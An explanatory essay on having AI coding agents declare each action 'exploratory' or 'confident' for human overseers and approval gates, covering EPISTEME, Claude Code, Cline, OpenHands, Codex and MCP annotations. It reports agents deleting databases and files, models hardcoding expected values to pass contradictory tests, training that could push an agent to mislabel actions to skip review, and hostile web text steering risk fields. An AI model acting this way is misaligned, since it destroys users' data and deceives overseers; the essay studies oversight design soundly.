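# Should AI agents declare whether each action is exploratory or confident?

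## The proposal and the setting it is meant for

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading what they return. Most agents today consist of a large language model and a program around it, called the harness. The model decides which tool call to make, such as a shell command, a file edit, a web request or a message to someone, and the harness carries it out (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026, *EPISTEME*). The harness then returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. Each tool call is an action.

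An AI agent's actions can delete files, spend money or reach other people's machines, so there is usually an overseer, a person responsible for watching, approving or stopping them. An approval gate is a point at which an action waits until a person, a rule or another model allows it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has all three kinds. In Manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Users can also write rules that allow a tool, forbid it or require Claude Code to ask before using it. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. It blocks actions that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to stem from hostile text the agent has read, and none of these criteria is the agent's own certainty.

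Gates have to apply before an action runs, because an agent can do damage faster than a person can review a log. Jeremy Crane, whose startup PocketOS makes software for car rental firms, described a coding agent that deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups during a routine task. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion took a single call to the hosting provider.

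Under the proposal, the agent labels each action "exploratory" or "confident" before taking it. "Exploratory" means that the agent is acting mainly for the information the action will return, and "confident" means that it expects the action to be correct and to advance the task. The overseer can read this action label next to the command, and a gate can use it to help decide whether the action runs or waits.

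### What a log of commands leaves out

Any harness can keep a log, so it is fair to ask what a label would add. Bobadilla and colleagues give an example. Someone asks an agent to make a failing test suite pass. The agent runs a `sed` command that turns line 22 of the test file into a comment, and then runs the tests. Perhaps it wanted to find out whether that line causes the failure and means to put it back. Perhaps it has switched off a check it could not satisfy. The command is the same either way. (One of Claude Code's more permissive modes approves `sed` by itself for ordinary files in the working directory, so there the question would not even reach the user.)

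Monperrus gives a more innocent example in *The Concept*, a web page about the same system. Running a project's tests with the command `pytest -q` is an experiment if the agent expects a particular failure, and a confirmation if it thinks it has finished. In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) argue more generally that an action's purpose can't be seen from the action alone. They say a usable record must also include the decision the agent faced, the evidence before and after the action, and the change in the evidence that the agent expected.

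More logging does not fill the gap. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Even with records like these, users often cannot work out why an agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint.

Monperrus finds the model's written reasoning too long, poorly matched to the tool calls, and increasingly withheld by providers. Passi and Singh go further, arguing that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong and that having an agent narrate its own motives is "a poor, if not harmful, substitute for reliable auditability". Their objection partly applies to action labels, which are also the agent's own account of itself. But they have explanations after the fact in mind, whereas a label comes before the action, when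 there is no outcome yet to fit the story to. Monperrus concedes that each reason his system collects is "a claim about an intention, not evidence of one". Unlike a bare command, though, a label provides a claim that someone can later check against the facts.

The agent's belief matters most when it is false. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* concerns Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, reported that it had tried to create a directory, failed, and then moved files as though the directory existed, which overwrote all but one of them. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), described a similar error by the model GPT-5.6, which sometimes deleted the user's home directory while trying to set up a temporary one. Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake". Neither report indicates how sure the agent was. But an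 agent that believes the directory exists would presumably be sincere in labeling each move confident, so the label would not guarantee that the belief is true.

### A payment job in five actions

Suppose a company runs a nightly job that charges its customers' cards, and one night the job fails. An engineer gives the repair to a coding agent and oversees its work. The agent takes five actions, and these are plausible labels for them.

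| Action | What the agent believes as it acts | Label | What the action changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the log | It does not know why the job failed | Exploratory | Nothing |
| Queries the database | The job crashed midway, so some customers may have paid and others not | Exploratory | Nothing, if the query only reads |
| Installs a package | An outdated version may be to blame, and the installer's output will show what was there | Exploratory | The software on the server |
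| Edits a configuration file | The new version needs the payment provider's current address, and the file has the old one | Confident | How the job runs from its next start |
| Restarts the service | The repair is complete and the job will run | Confident | Outstanding charges go to real cards |

The label for the package installation is debatable. The agent could have looked up the version without installing anything, so the engineer might well say that the agent had already begun the repair. The restart could also carry either label. An agent with doubts about its edit might restart the service to see whether the job still crashes. "Exploratory" would then be the truthful label, but the charges would still go out.

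So an exploratory action can be harmful, and the simple version of the proposal doesn't specify which label should make a gate hold an action. An engineer who takes "exploratory" to mean "only looking" would let the action through, while one who takes it to mean "not sure" would want to review it first. The choice hardly matters for the log, but it determines whether a tentative restart goes ahead without review.

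Someone who labels the run afterwards may also label an action differently from the agent, which has to choose a label before it knows how the run will end. A labelling guide in *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) reserves "exploratory" for informative probes that lie off the main path to success, such as testing a reasonable hypothesis that turns out to be wrong. If the log leads straight to the repair, reading it may count as part of that path rather than as exploratory.

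### Where the idea comes from

No single paper founded the proposal. Its parts come from robotics, from research on language models and from the approval prompts in coding tools.

Roboticists explored this idea earlier under the name machine self-confidence. For a symposium on the subject in November 2015, AAAI (2015), the main American association for AI research, described an agent's "sense of confidence" as its perceived ability to carry out its tasks. The estimate was to cover uncertainty about the world, the machine's own state, and its reasoning and execution. It was meant for people who supervised machines without steering them. *The 2015 AAAI Fall Symposium Series Reports* (Ahmed, Bello and colleagues, 2016) records agreement that self-confidence could be a useful shortcut to trust and coordination, but also that the discussion raised the question of whether a machine should always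 report its self-confidence honestly.

Early schemes were simple. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017) summarizes a proposal by Aitken that rated self-confidence from −1 (a complete lack of confidence in achieving the mission) to 1 (complete confidence), with 0 for total uncertainty. In work by Hutchins and colleagues from 2015, experts assigned the values in advance for each scenario. In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), the machine instead computes the values from information it already has from setting up and solving its task. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) develops this into five indicators: the outcome the machine expects, the quality of its problem-solving method, the validity of its model of the world, its fit with what the user wants, and its past experience.

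This work differs from action labels in two ways. First, the machines that Israelsen and colleagues study plan with Markov decision processes, mathematical models that set out the possible states, actions and rewards, and the planning produces the figures for a confidence estimate. A language model that writes shell commands has no such explicit model, and its label may be just more text that it generates. Second, the robotics work rates a machine's fitness for a task as a whole and does not sort single actions by purpose. An agent has a reason to explore when it lacks information, so the closest match to "exploratory" in this work is a theme from the 2015 symposium, whether the agent has enough information to assess the situation and choose a course of action.

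Language model researchers came to study confidence largely through question answering, where a model can state how sure it is of its answer. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Work on agents extended the study of confidence from answers to actions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 system, the Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent, which answers directly when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise uses its tools. *Towards Reducible Uncertainty Modeling for Reliable Large Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the idea to a whole conversation about booking a flight. Early doubt should prompt the agent to ask about dates or budget, and the replies can reduce that doubt until the agent can act with confidence. The payment job similarly moves from exploratory labels to confident ones. In both papers, however,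 the agent uses its uncertainty to choose its own next step, while the proposal would have it show that uncertainty to somebody else.

Coding tools can show the agent's declaration in an approval prompt, when a person is already looking at a single action and deciding whether to allow it. Claude Code also has a plan mode that separates exploring from changing. The agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source until the user approves. The user sets this separation for a whole stretch of work, and the agent doesn't declare whether each action is exploratory or confident.

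EPISTEME comes closest to the full proposal. Its harness runs a shell command only if the model gives a reason and picks one of seven action types. Two of these, `collect-info` and `test-hypothesis`, cover most of what "exploratory" means, though the list has no "exploratory" type and Monperrus shows the harness rejecting a call of type "explore". There is no field for how sure the agent is. Experiments with EPISTEME therefore test declarations of purpose, which are similar to the "exploratory" label, but barely test the "confident" label.

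### Three tests

The labels are worth asking for if they are true, help the overseer, and stay true when something depends on them. Hardly anyone has tested the proposal as a whole against these conditions. Most of the evidence comes from related research on how well models judge their own answers, how people work with automated advice, and how people approve tool use.

The two labels make different kinds of claim. "Confident" on the configuration edit is a forecast that the edit will work, and we can test it by counting how often such edits do. "Exploratory" on the database query states the query's purpose. To check that, we have to look at what the agent did with the rows it got back, because a success rate doesn't show why the agent ran the query.

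A true label can still be useless. If the agent marks all five actions confident, and nearly all such actions do work, the labels don't help the engineer decide which one to check. Labels help only if they improve the engineer's reliance, which is the extent to which a person acts on a system's output or actions. With labels, the engineer should catch more of the restarts that would charge a customer twice, and spend less time reading logs, than without them. But labels might also lead the engineer to approve a restart marked "confident" that would otherwise have been checked carefully, or they might add more reading for someone already tired of approval prompts.

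Then suppose that the labels have been accurate for a month, and the company starts letting exploratory actions run at once while confident ones wait for the engineer. If the developer keeps training the agent and rewards quick repairs, the agent will get more reward when it calls the restart exploratory. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whichever label gets the repair done sooner. If confident actions ran at once instead, the agent would gain by calling the restart confident. A month of accurate labels that nobody acted on is therefore weak evidence that the labels would stay accurate under either rule.

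## What "exploratory" and "confident" mean

"Exploratory" describes an action's purpose and "confident" mainly describes a probability, so the two are not opposites. An agent can be confident about an action meant to learn something and doubtful about one meant to finish the job.

A third question is how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. Neither word covers this, though an engineer watching the payment job would probably want to know it first.

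### Purpose, probability and stakes

What counts as "right" depends on the action's purpose. A repair is right if it has the effect the agent wants, and a query is right if it returns the information the agent is looking for, even if that information is bad news. By that standard, these are plausible answers for the five actions of the payment job.

| Action | What is it for? | How likely is it to be right? | What if it is wrong? |
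|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the log | Learning | Very likely to show where the job stopped | The agent loses a few seconds |
| Queries the database | Learning | Likely to show who has paid, if the job recorded each charge as it went | There is nothing to undo, though a heavy query can slow a live database |
| Installs a package | Both: the output reveals the old version, and the new version may be the cure | Almost certain to reveal the version, much less certain to cure anything | Other programs may break, but the agent can reinstall the old version if it noted which one it was |
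| Edits a configuration file | Advancing the task | Likely to give the job the correct address | Nothing happens until the next start, and changing one line back undoes it |
| Restarts the service | Advancing the task | Less likely than the edit | Some customers pay twice, and refunds take days |

The package installation has two purposes, so it needs a probability for each. The restart needs only one probability, but it depends on everything before it. If the diagnosis, the edit and the list of customers who have already paid each independently have a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 86%.

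How sure an agent needs to be before acting depends on the stakes. Suppose an action gains 10 if it is right and loses L if it is wrong. Taking it is better than doing nothing when its probability of being right exceeds L / (10 + L). This threshold is 9% for an easily fixed edit, where L is 1, and 99% for a restart where L is 1,000. An agent that is 95% sure of both actions could truthfully call both confident, but the engineer should still stop the restart.

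### Acting in order to know

Cognitive scientists distinguished acting to learn from acting to get something done long before there were AI agents. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) define a pragmatic action as one whose primary function is to bring the agent closer to its physical goal. An epistemic action is a physical action whose primary function is to improve the agent's thinking, by reducing the memory it needs, the number of steps or the chance of error.

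Their evidence comes from people playing Tetris, in which the player turns and shifts falling pieces to fill rows. Players turned the pieces more than they needed to place them, even though they had very little time. A piece with four distinct orientations arrives in a random one, so it should need 1.5 turns on average. Players exceeded the expected number for every type of piece.

Players sometimes turned a piece within 100 milliseconds, before it was fully in view, which reveals its whole shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Kirsh and Maglio therefore reject the idea that the extra turns are false starts, in which players guess early where a piece will go and then change their minds. Players were also more likely to turn a piece this early when the visible part could belong to more than one piece and the column did not show which. When the column did show which piece it was, they turned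 it early no more often than a piece that was already unambiguous.

An even clearer case occurred in about 1% of drops, when the player first ran the piece to the wall and back, apparently to count the columns. This takes the piece away from its target, so it makes no sense as a pragmatic move. It was also more common before long drops, where it is easier to misjudge the column. Experts' ordinary drops averaged under 16 squares, while the drops they checked this way averaged 20.

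A coding agent does something similar when it runs a snippet to see what it prints, or when it comments out a line of a test file, runs the tests and restores the line. In the second case, the files end up as they were, but the agent knows more. "Epistemic" is a broader term than "exploratory", though. Kirsh and Maglio count tying a string around a finger as epistemic, and the equivalent for an agent would be writing itself a to-do list. The list helps the agent think, but the agent doesn't write it to find anything out, so "exploratory" would be an odd label.

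Kirsh and Maglio also point out that one action can serve both purposes. Turning a piece toward its final position may also help the player recognize the piece. They suggest scoring each action separately for its physical and informational benefits. They add that one often can't estimate the informational benefit without knowing what the agent is trying to work out. This is another reason to ask the agent for its purpose.

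Researchers disagree about whether skilled players take more of these actions. Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, found that players later undo a larger proportion of their moves as they improve. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, reached the opposite conclusion about epistemic actions in the same game. The distinction holds either way, but an overseer shouldn't take a long run of exploratory labels as a sign of either skill or incompetence.

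### When the agent is sure that it should test

An exploratory action is worth its cost if it sufficiently improves a later decision. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information. It is the difference between what the agent can expect if it chooses after seeing a result and what it can expect if it chooses now:

value of information = Σᵣ P(r) × maxₐ E[gain from a | r] − maxₐ E[gain from a]

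Here r is a possible result of the test and P(r) is its probability. The letter a stands for an action the agent could take next, E is the average gain it expects from that action, and max picks the action with the highest average.

Suppose a bug has cause A with probability 0.6 and cause B with probability 0.4. The right fix gains 10 points and the wrong one loses 5. Fixing A at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, and fixing B is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1, so an agent that has to choose now should fix A. A test that reveals the cause would let it choose the right fix every time and gain 10, so the value of the information is 10 − 4 = 6. If running the test loses 1 point, testing and then fixing is worth 9.

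The agent would run this test only for its result, which makes it exploratory. But the agent can be confident that the test is the right step while doubting what causes the bug, even if its estimate of 0.6 is wrong. If A has probability p, fixing A at once is worth 15p − 5 and fixing B at once is worth 10 − 15p. Neither is worth more than 9, the value of testing first, unless p is above 14/15 or below 1/15. So the agent should still test first if its estimate for cause A is anywhere between 7% and 93%.

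A less reliable test is worth less. If it identifies the right cause 80% of the time, whether that is A or B, its value falls from 6 to 3. At 60% it is worth nothing, because even a result of B would leave the two causes equally likely, and the agent would have no reason to switch from A. *Troubleshooting Under Uncertainty* (1994) applies the same rule to repairs, where an observation is valuable only if it lowers the expected cost.

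Sometimes a repair also serves as a test. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 1996) gives the example of a printer driver file that may be corrupt. Checking the file directly is very hard, but one can reinstall it and see whether the printer works. The package installation in the payment job is much like this. The paper also considers changes that a troubleshooter makes only to learn something, such as printing locally to find out whether the fault lies in the network. Its formula for the cost of such a test includes the cost of changing the setting and changing it back, so even a change made only to learn something may need to be undone.

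Their method also shows that the question of how likely an action is to be right is ambiguous. When exactly one part of a device is faulty and each part can be inspected, the plan with the lowest average cost starts with the part that has the highest probability of being faulty per unit of inspection cost. Suppose one part has a 20% chance of being faulty and costs 1 to inspect, while another has a 50% chance and costs 10. The first part has the higher ratio, 0.2 against 0.05. An agent should be confident that this is the part to inspect first, but should also expect to find nothing wrong with it. If the harness requires a probability, its instructions have to specify whether the agent should estimate the chance that this is the best next step or the chance that the suspicion behind it is correct.

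### When the agent acts in doubt

Now suppose the payment provider stops accepting charges in ten minutes, the test takes an hour, and a late fix gains nothing. This time there are three possible causes, A with probability 0.4 and B and C with 0.3 each. Fixing A at once is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1, which is better than doing nothing, so the agent should attempt the repair even though it will probably fail.

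Neither "confident" nor "exploratory" accurately describes this repair. The agent thinks it is more likely to be wrong than right, and it isn't making the repair to learn anything. A failed attempt would rule out cause A, but the agent would have no time left to use that knowledge.

This can happen even when delay only reduces the reward. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies a game in which one of several boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can commit to a box at once, or it can check a box first, which multiplies any later winnings by a discount between 0 and 1. After checking, it can't expect to win more than the discount, so it should commit as soon as its probability for one box exceeds the discount. That requires near certainty if the discount is 0.95, but a 35% chance is enough if the discount is 0.3.

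Ding and colleagues tested how well language models make this choice, but did not ask them to label their actions. Still, their terms fit the problem better than the proposal's. They divide actions into exploring and committing. Committing means ending the task with a final result, which an agent can do at any level of certainty. This division still leaves a borderline case. In their file-reading task, the agent can run code based on its current guess about the file's format. The output may contain the answer, or only an error that helps the agent guess again.

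### "Exploratory" with hindsight

The annotation guide in *Agent-Editing World Model* sorts actions into critical, exploratory and noisy, and what it calls exploratory has little to do with the agent's purpose. The annotator is itself a language model, and it reads the whole run, including what happened after the action. For terminal tasks, its instructions amount to asking what the run would have lost without the action:

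- If the run would have lost a necessary change, a decisive diagnosis or an important check, the action is critical.
- If it would have lost only useful information about a plausible side branch, the action is exploratory.
- If it would have lost neither, the action is noisy. Repeating a failed command without changing anything is a typical case.

Annotators who are unsure whether an action is critical or exploratory should choose exploratory unless it contributes concretely to the direct path. If they are unsure whether it is exploratory or noisy, they should choose exploratory only if the result materially narrows the next decision. This second rule comes close to requiring that the information have some value. It also fills a gap in the proposal, which would let an agent call any pointless command exploratory.

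However, the scheme can reverse the proposal's labels. The test that revealed the cause of the bug would be critical because the fix depended on it, and the guide says that "an inspection is not automatically exploratory". A repair that the agent meant as a real fix could be exploratory if it failed and the failure exposed a wrong assumption. The agent's reasoning doesn't determine the label either, because according to the guide it "describes intent but is not proof".

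These labels are hard to predict without hindsight. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that annotated the benchmark, matched 61% of the labels when given only what the agent had seen before acting. A model trained to predict the labels matched 72.5%. Its "exploratory" predictions were the least reliable, at 57.5% correct. All these figures come from the easier cases, because the benchmark contains only actions that the annotator had labeled the same way three times.

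This was a test of models judging the usefulness of other agents' actions, and no agent declared a purpose. Still, the gap between foresight and hindsight would make such annotations a poor answer key for action labels, even truthful ones. (Whether an agent's behavior fits its declared purpose is a separate question.)

### Two words or separate fields

An agent could fill in one field for an action's purpose and another for the probability that the agent is right, instead of labeling the action "exploratory" or "confident." Four combinations of purpose and probability show where the two forms differ.

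| | The agent is sure | The agent is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **To learn** | A test that will reveal the cause: both labels fit | A search for a log in a folder that may not exist: "exploratory" fits |
| **To advance the task** | An edit to the address in the configuration file: "confident" fits | A last-minute repair: neither label fits |

The two-word label has three advantages. An engineer can read it at a glance, which matters if there are dozens of approval prompts in an afternoon. The agent has to choose one word or the other and can't give an uninformative 60%. A gate can also apply a rule to the word without anyone setting a threshold.

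A number can also look more precise than it is. Ding and colleagues asked a language model how likely it was to answer factual questions correctly. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of about 62 percentage points. When they rescaled the figures using the model's record on other questions, the gap shrank to about 3 points. The results may be different for an agent's actions. A model that overrates itself would presumably overuse the word "confident" too, and a single word gives the developer much less to rescale, so the result favors the two-word label less than it may seem to.

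The two labels leave out several distinctions. An engineer can't tell whether "confident" means 70% or 99%, or whether an agent that says "exploratory" is sure the test will be informative. When an action has two purposes, like the package installation, the agent can report only one of them. The problem is most serious for the doubtful repair, where the agent has to misstate either its purpose or its certainty just when a person with better information could help most.

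The problem comes from using one pair of words to record both how sure the agent is and what the action is for. Redefining the words to record only one of these would make them consistent. If "exploratory" covers everything the agent is unsure of, the last-minute repair gets a label, but an engineer may still read it as "only looking". If "confident" covers everything that isn't exploratory, the label records only the action's purpose, but the word implies a certainty the agent may not have.

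Separate fields avoid this and can be short, as in "to learn, 95%". But the agent could get either one wrong, and someone has to define what the percentage refers to.

Neither form records the stakes. The agent could also declare those, but it may misjudge them for the same reason it misjudges the action. Gemini CLI, for example, would presumably have called its file moves harmless. The harness can often determine without relying on the agent whether there is a backup, or whether real cards will be charged, by checking the command and the system it affects.

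## How an agent attaches a label to an action

A language model calls a tool by writing the tool's name and a value for each of its arguments, and a label can be one more argument. For the restart in the payment job, the agent might write:

```json
{
  "command": "systemctl restart billing",
  "label": "confident"
}
```

Before the model calls a tool, the harness gives it a schema that lists the tool's arguments. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a common standard for connecting models to tools, a schema can also mark arguments as required and restrict an argument to a few permitted words. The model fills in the arguments, and the harness checks them against the schema. If the label is missing or isn't a permitted word, the command doesn't run, and the model gets an error message that helps it correct the call. Otherwise the harness runs the command and stores the label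 with the result.

Schema checks cover only the form of a call. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes a call that fits the schema from a call that can run. A command to restart a service that doesn't exist fits the schema but fails. The word "confident" passes the check with any command, even when the label is false.

### Seven types and a reason

EPISTEME requires two fields, a type and a reason. The table below gives Bobadilla and colleagues' definitions of the seven types, and its last column applies them to the payment job.

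| Type | What the agent declares | May files change? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `collect-info` | It is observing, to build understanding | No | Reading the log |
| `test-hypothesis` | It is running an experiment to confirm or refute a belief | No | Querying the database to see whether the job stopped at a particular customer |
| `verify` | It is repeating a known check on finished work | No | Checking the syntax of the edited configuration |
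| `setup` | It is preparing the environment, as a means to the result | Yes | Installing the package |
| `change-state` | It is making a lasting change that belongs to the result | Yes | Restarting the service |
| `revert` | It is undoing a change that proved wrong | Yes | Reinstalling the old version |
| `cleanup` | It is removing temporary files it created | Only by deletion | Deleting its copy of the log |

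As with `pytest -q`, the type depends on the agent's situation. In one of Monperrus's demonstrations, an agent ran a Python script and gave the call the type `change-state`, because the script produced the summary file the user wanted.

The reason must have at least 20 characters and should explain the intent. In the first version of the harness, an agent that labeled an action a hypothesis test also had to state the belief it was testing and what would refute it. For the database query, it might write, "The job stopped at customer 412; a charge to a later customer would refute this." This takes much more work than labeling the action "exploratory". Monperrus found that a frontier model mostly avoided the hypothesis-test label and did not invent hypotheses to satisfy the rule.

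Bobadilla and colleagues list only a missing type, an unknown type, or a reason that is too short as grounds for rejection. In their experiments, two other models chose `test-hypothesis` for 36% of shell commands. The models and tasks differ from Monperrus's, so dropping the rule may not explain the higher use. But a label that takes little effort to justify is presumably easier to overuse.

EPISTEME's tools for reading and editing files take a reason but no type. The harness assigns `collect-info` to reads and `change-state` to edits. Monperrus argues that the tool already determines the type, so asking the model for it would only give the model a chance to lie. But if the agent uses the editing tool to comment out a test line as an experiment, the harness still records a lasting change, and only the reason can show that the change was meant to be temporary.

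### Checking the type against the effects

An agent that declares one of the first three types is claiming that its command will change nothing, so the harness can catch some false declarations. Monperrus's version checked the command's text. If an agent declared `collect-info` but the command contained `rm`, `git commit` or a `>` that writes output to a file, the harness could block the command or require a different type.

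This check runs before any damage happens, but it can be wrong. A command to delete a file that doesn't exist looks destructive but changes nothing, and a Python script can overwrite files without containing any suspicious word. Bobadilla and colleagues therefore use the check only to issue warnings. Their harness also compares the files in the agent's working folder before and after each call, and records a contradiction if a "read-only" call has changed one or if a `revert` touches a file that no earlier `change-state` had changed. Operators can list protected files, such as the tests, and the harness flags any change to them, whatever type the agent declared.

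The more reliable check happens after the call has run, too late to prevent the change. EPISTEME can run in two modes. In monitor mode, it rejects only badly formed declarations and records everything else. In guardrail mode, it also blocks calls that are declared read-only but contain a command that writes.

The check detects whether files changed, but an agent can change a file while exploring. If an agent uses a shell command to comment out a test line as an experiment, it can truthfully declare `test-hypothesis`, but EPISTEME would record a contradiction because that type must be read-only. `change-state` would also be wrong, since the change isn't meant to last. Among the types that permit changes, only `setup` comes close. The vocabulary defines actions taken to learn as having no effects, so it has no good label for a temporary change made in order to learn.

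The comparison also covers only files in the working folder. EPISTEME runs commands in a sandbox without network access, so they have no outside effects that the comparison could miss. But the payment job would need access to the payment provider, and a charge to a customer's card would not show up as a changed file.

### What the journals contained

Monperrus first demonstrated the harness on two tasks. In the first, a frontier model fixed four logic errors in a script that summarizes orders, making 8 calls and passing the task's final check. In the second, it had to find and remove unused functions from a software package while keeping the tests working. It passed again with 15 calls, of which 10 were `collect-info`, 4 were `change-state` and 1 was `verify`. The agent made eight reads and scanned the code's structure before its first edit, which is sensible because deleting the wrong function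 would break something.

In a failed run, a weaker model working on the order script justified a hypothesis test partly by writing that "unique_customers should be 4 (Alice, Carol, Dave, Frank)". The correct count was seven, because the script's documentation specified the names across all orders. The mistake was in the journal before the final check reported it, so a supervisor reading the reasons could have caught it. The label "exploratory" alone would have given the supervisor no cause for concern, because the agent really was testing a belief.

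Monperrus did not run the same tasks without declarations, so these demonstrations don't show that the declarations made the agent work better. Monperrus also warns that a model can write a plausible reason for a bad command, and that the harness's checks are too shallow to stop a model that keeps trying to bypass them.

Bobadilla and colleagues ran a larger experiment on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Two models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. In 44 of those, the agent admitted cheating in a reason it gave. In one such reason, the agent described "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests".

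The free-text reasons exposed the cheating in 90% of the 49 cheating runs. The declared types contradicted the observed effects in only 3 of those runs (6%), and the reasons exposed the same 3. One cause is that the models usually cheated through the file tools, for which they declare no type. But asking for one might not have changed much, since an agent that hard-codes the expected answers can truthfully declare a lasting change.

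The 90% is also not a detection rate for everyday use, because two people judged the reasons in runs already known to involve cheating. That is easier than finding those runs among hundreds of honest ones. Again, there were no runs without declarations for comparison, so the requirement's effect on how often agents cheat is unknown.

The two models declared `collect-info` or `test-hypothesis` on 75% of their shell commands. If all of those were labeled "exploratory", an overseer would learn little from the label on any one command.

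### Fields that coding tools already use

Some coding tools already let the model fill in a field that affects whether a person sees a command before it runs. In Cline, a coding agent, the model sets a flag named `requires_approval` on each terminal command. According to Cline's *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode*, the tool has no fixed list of permitted commands. The model commonly treats `git status` and `npm test` as safe, and commonly requires approval for installing a package, deleting or moving files, or editing a file with `sed -i`. Users can let either the safe commands or all commands run without a prompt. In Cline's software development kit, by contrast, developers can set automatic approval for a whole tool in code.

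According to OpenHands' *Security*, the harness of this coding agent adds a required `security_risk` field to the schema of every tool that can change something. The model enters low, medium, high or unknown, and the harness takes the value out of the call and applies the user's policy to it. By default, only actions rated high or unknown wait for approval, so file edits, a typical example of medium risk, go ahead.

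Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a field for requesting permission to leave its sandbox. A change to its instructions, titled *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead*, tells the model to set the field to "require_escalated" and add a one-sentence justification.

Required fields of this kind are therefore practical, but the ones in these three tools describe the stakes of a command or the permission it needs, not the agent's purpose or certainty. Ideally, the model would flag the restart in the payment job in all three tools, whether it was sure of the repair or only trying it out.

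The model fills in the field, so text that influences the model can influence the field. An example program in OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* asks the agent to print "hello world" and mark the action as high-risk, in order to trigger the approval prompt. A hostile web page could contain an instruction to mark an action as low-risk. The guide acknowledges that people can manipulate the model, and it offers fixed rules that rate the same action. The highest rating is the one used.

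The guide's sample prompt shows the person approving an action the model's summary of it, followed by the action's first 100 characters. If a command is longer than that, the person has to rely on the summary for the rest.

### Labels on tools

Model Context Protocol has labels called annotations, but a tool's developer writes them once for all uses of the tool. The four annotations indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool without annotations counts as risky on all four. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before calling a tool annotated as destructive, even if the tool is also annotated as read-only.

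An annotation can't distinguish between two uses of the same tool. A shell can both read the log and restart the service, so a cautious annotation meant for the restart also applies to reading the log. To address this, *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes that the client send the intended arguments before a call and get back information about that particular call. In April 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* still listed annotations that change between calls as an open question.

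Even with this remedy, some information would have to come from the agent. The tool's developer may know that a restart charges every outstanding card, which the agent may have overlooked, but the developer can't know whether the agent thinks the repair is complete or is testing a guess.

When contributors to the Model Context Protocol were discussing tool annotations, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. They decided to call every annotation a hint, which clients must distrust unless it comes from a trusted server. According to Model Context Protocol, anything that requires a guarantee should be enforced with a sandbox or network controls. Action labels are harder to trust than tool annotations because an agent writes a new label with every call, whereas a company can examine a tool and its developer once.

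### Fields for confidence

*MARC* (c4tz, 2026), an Internet-Draft, describes a more elaborate format than EPISTEME's, with several fields for confidence. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the body that develops internet standards, and this one was a work in progress that expired on 4 November 2026.

MARC describes a system that repeatedly chooses one of seven actions: answer, ask for clarification, retrieve evidence, use another tool, think further, decline, or pass the case to a human. Before it settles on an answer, the system estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether it can handle the request reliably with what it has. If it then chooses an answer, it estimates how likely that answer is to be right. c4tz separates the two estimates partly because of evidence that committing to an answer biases a model's confidence.

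In the draft's example, the first estimate is 0.41 and the main source of doubt is an ambiguous request, with a score of 0.78. The system asks a question, and the second estimate stays empty because there is no answer to rate yet.

Another field specifies whether the displayed rating of low, medium or high refers to the answer, the suitability of answering directly, or the suitability of the chosen action. By default, MARC's rating for a tool call refers to the suitability of answering directly, so "low" beside a database query would mean that the agent shouldn't answer without running the query. An engineer overseeing the agent could easily misread it as doubt about the query itself.

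MARC is also better suited to answering questions than to making repairs. Both the package installation and the restart would count as tool use, after which the system reassesses whether it can answer. The format has no field for whether a tool call is meant to gather information or to change something.

Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, presented at a student workshop, plans to pair a confidence score with an action type at every step. The agent declares neither. A program would group tool calls into six to ten types, such as information retrieval or code execution, and would calculate confidence from the probabilities that the model gives to the words it generates. The score for step t is

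cₜ = δ × rₜ + (1 − δ) × cₜ₋₁ × γ

Here rₜ is the raw confidence at this step, cₜ₋₁ is the score from the previous step, and δ sets how much the new step counts. The factor γ is lower when the last tool result was further from the model's prediction. If each result falls into exactly one category, such as success or error, γ is the probability the model had assigned to that category.

Suppose δ is 0.4, the raw confidence is 0.8 and the previous score was 0.7. If the model had given the last result a probability of 1, γ is 1 and the new score is 0.32 + 0.42 = 0.74. If that probability was only 0.2, the new score is 0.32 + 0.084, or about 0.40. An agent that has just received an unexpected error would start its next step with a lower score, even if its reasoning sounds as confident as before.

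Mao intends to test whether scores with types predict failure better than scores alone. The result would help show whether an overseer benefits from having both. But the types describe the operation, not its purpose. A query would count as retrieval whether the agent ran it to investigate the crash or to prepare the list of customers to charge.
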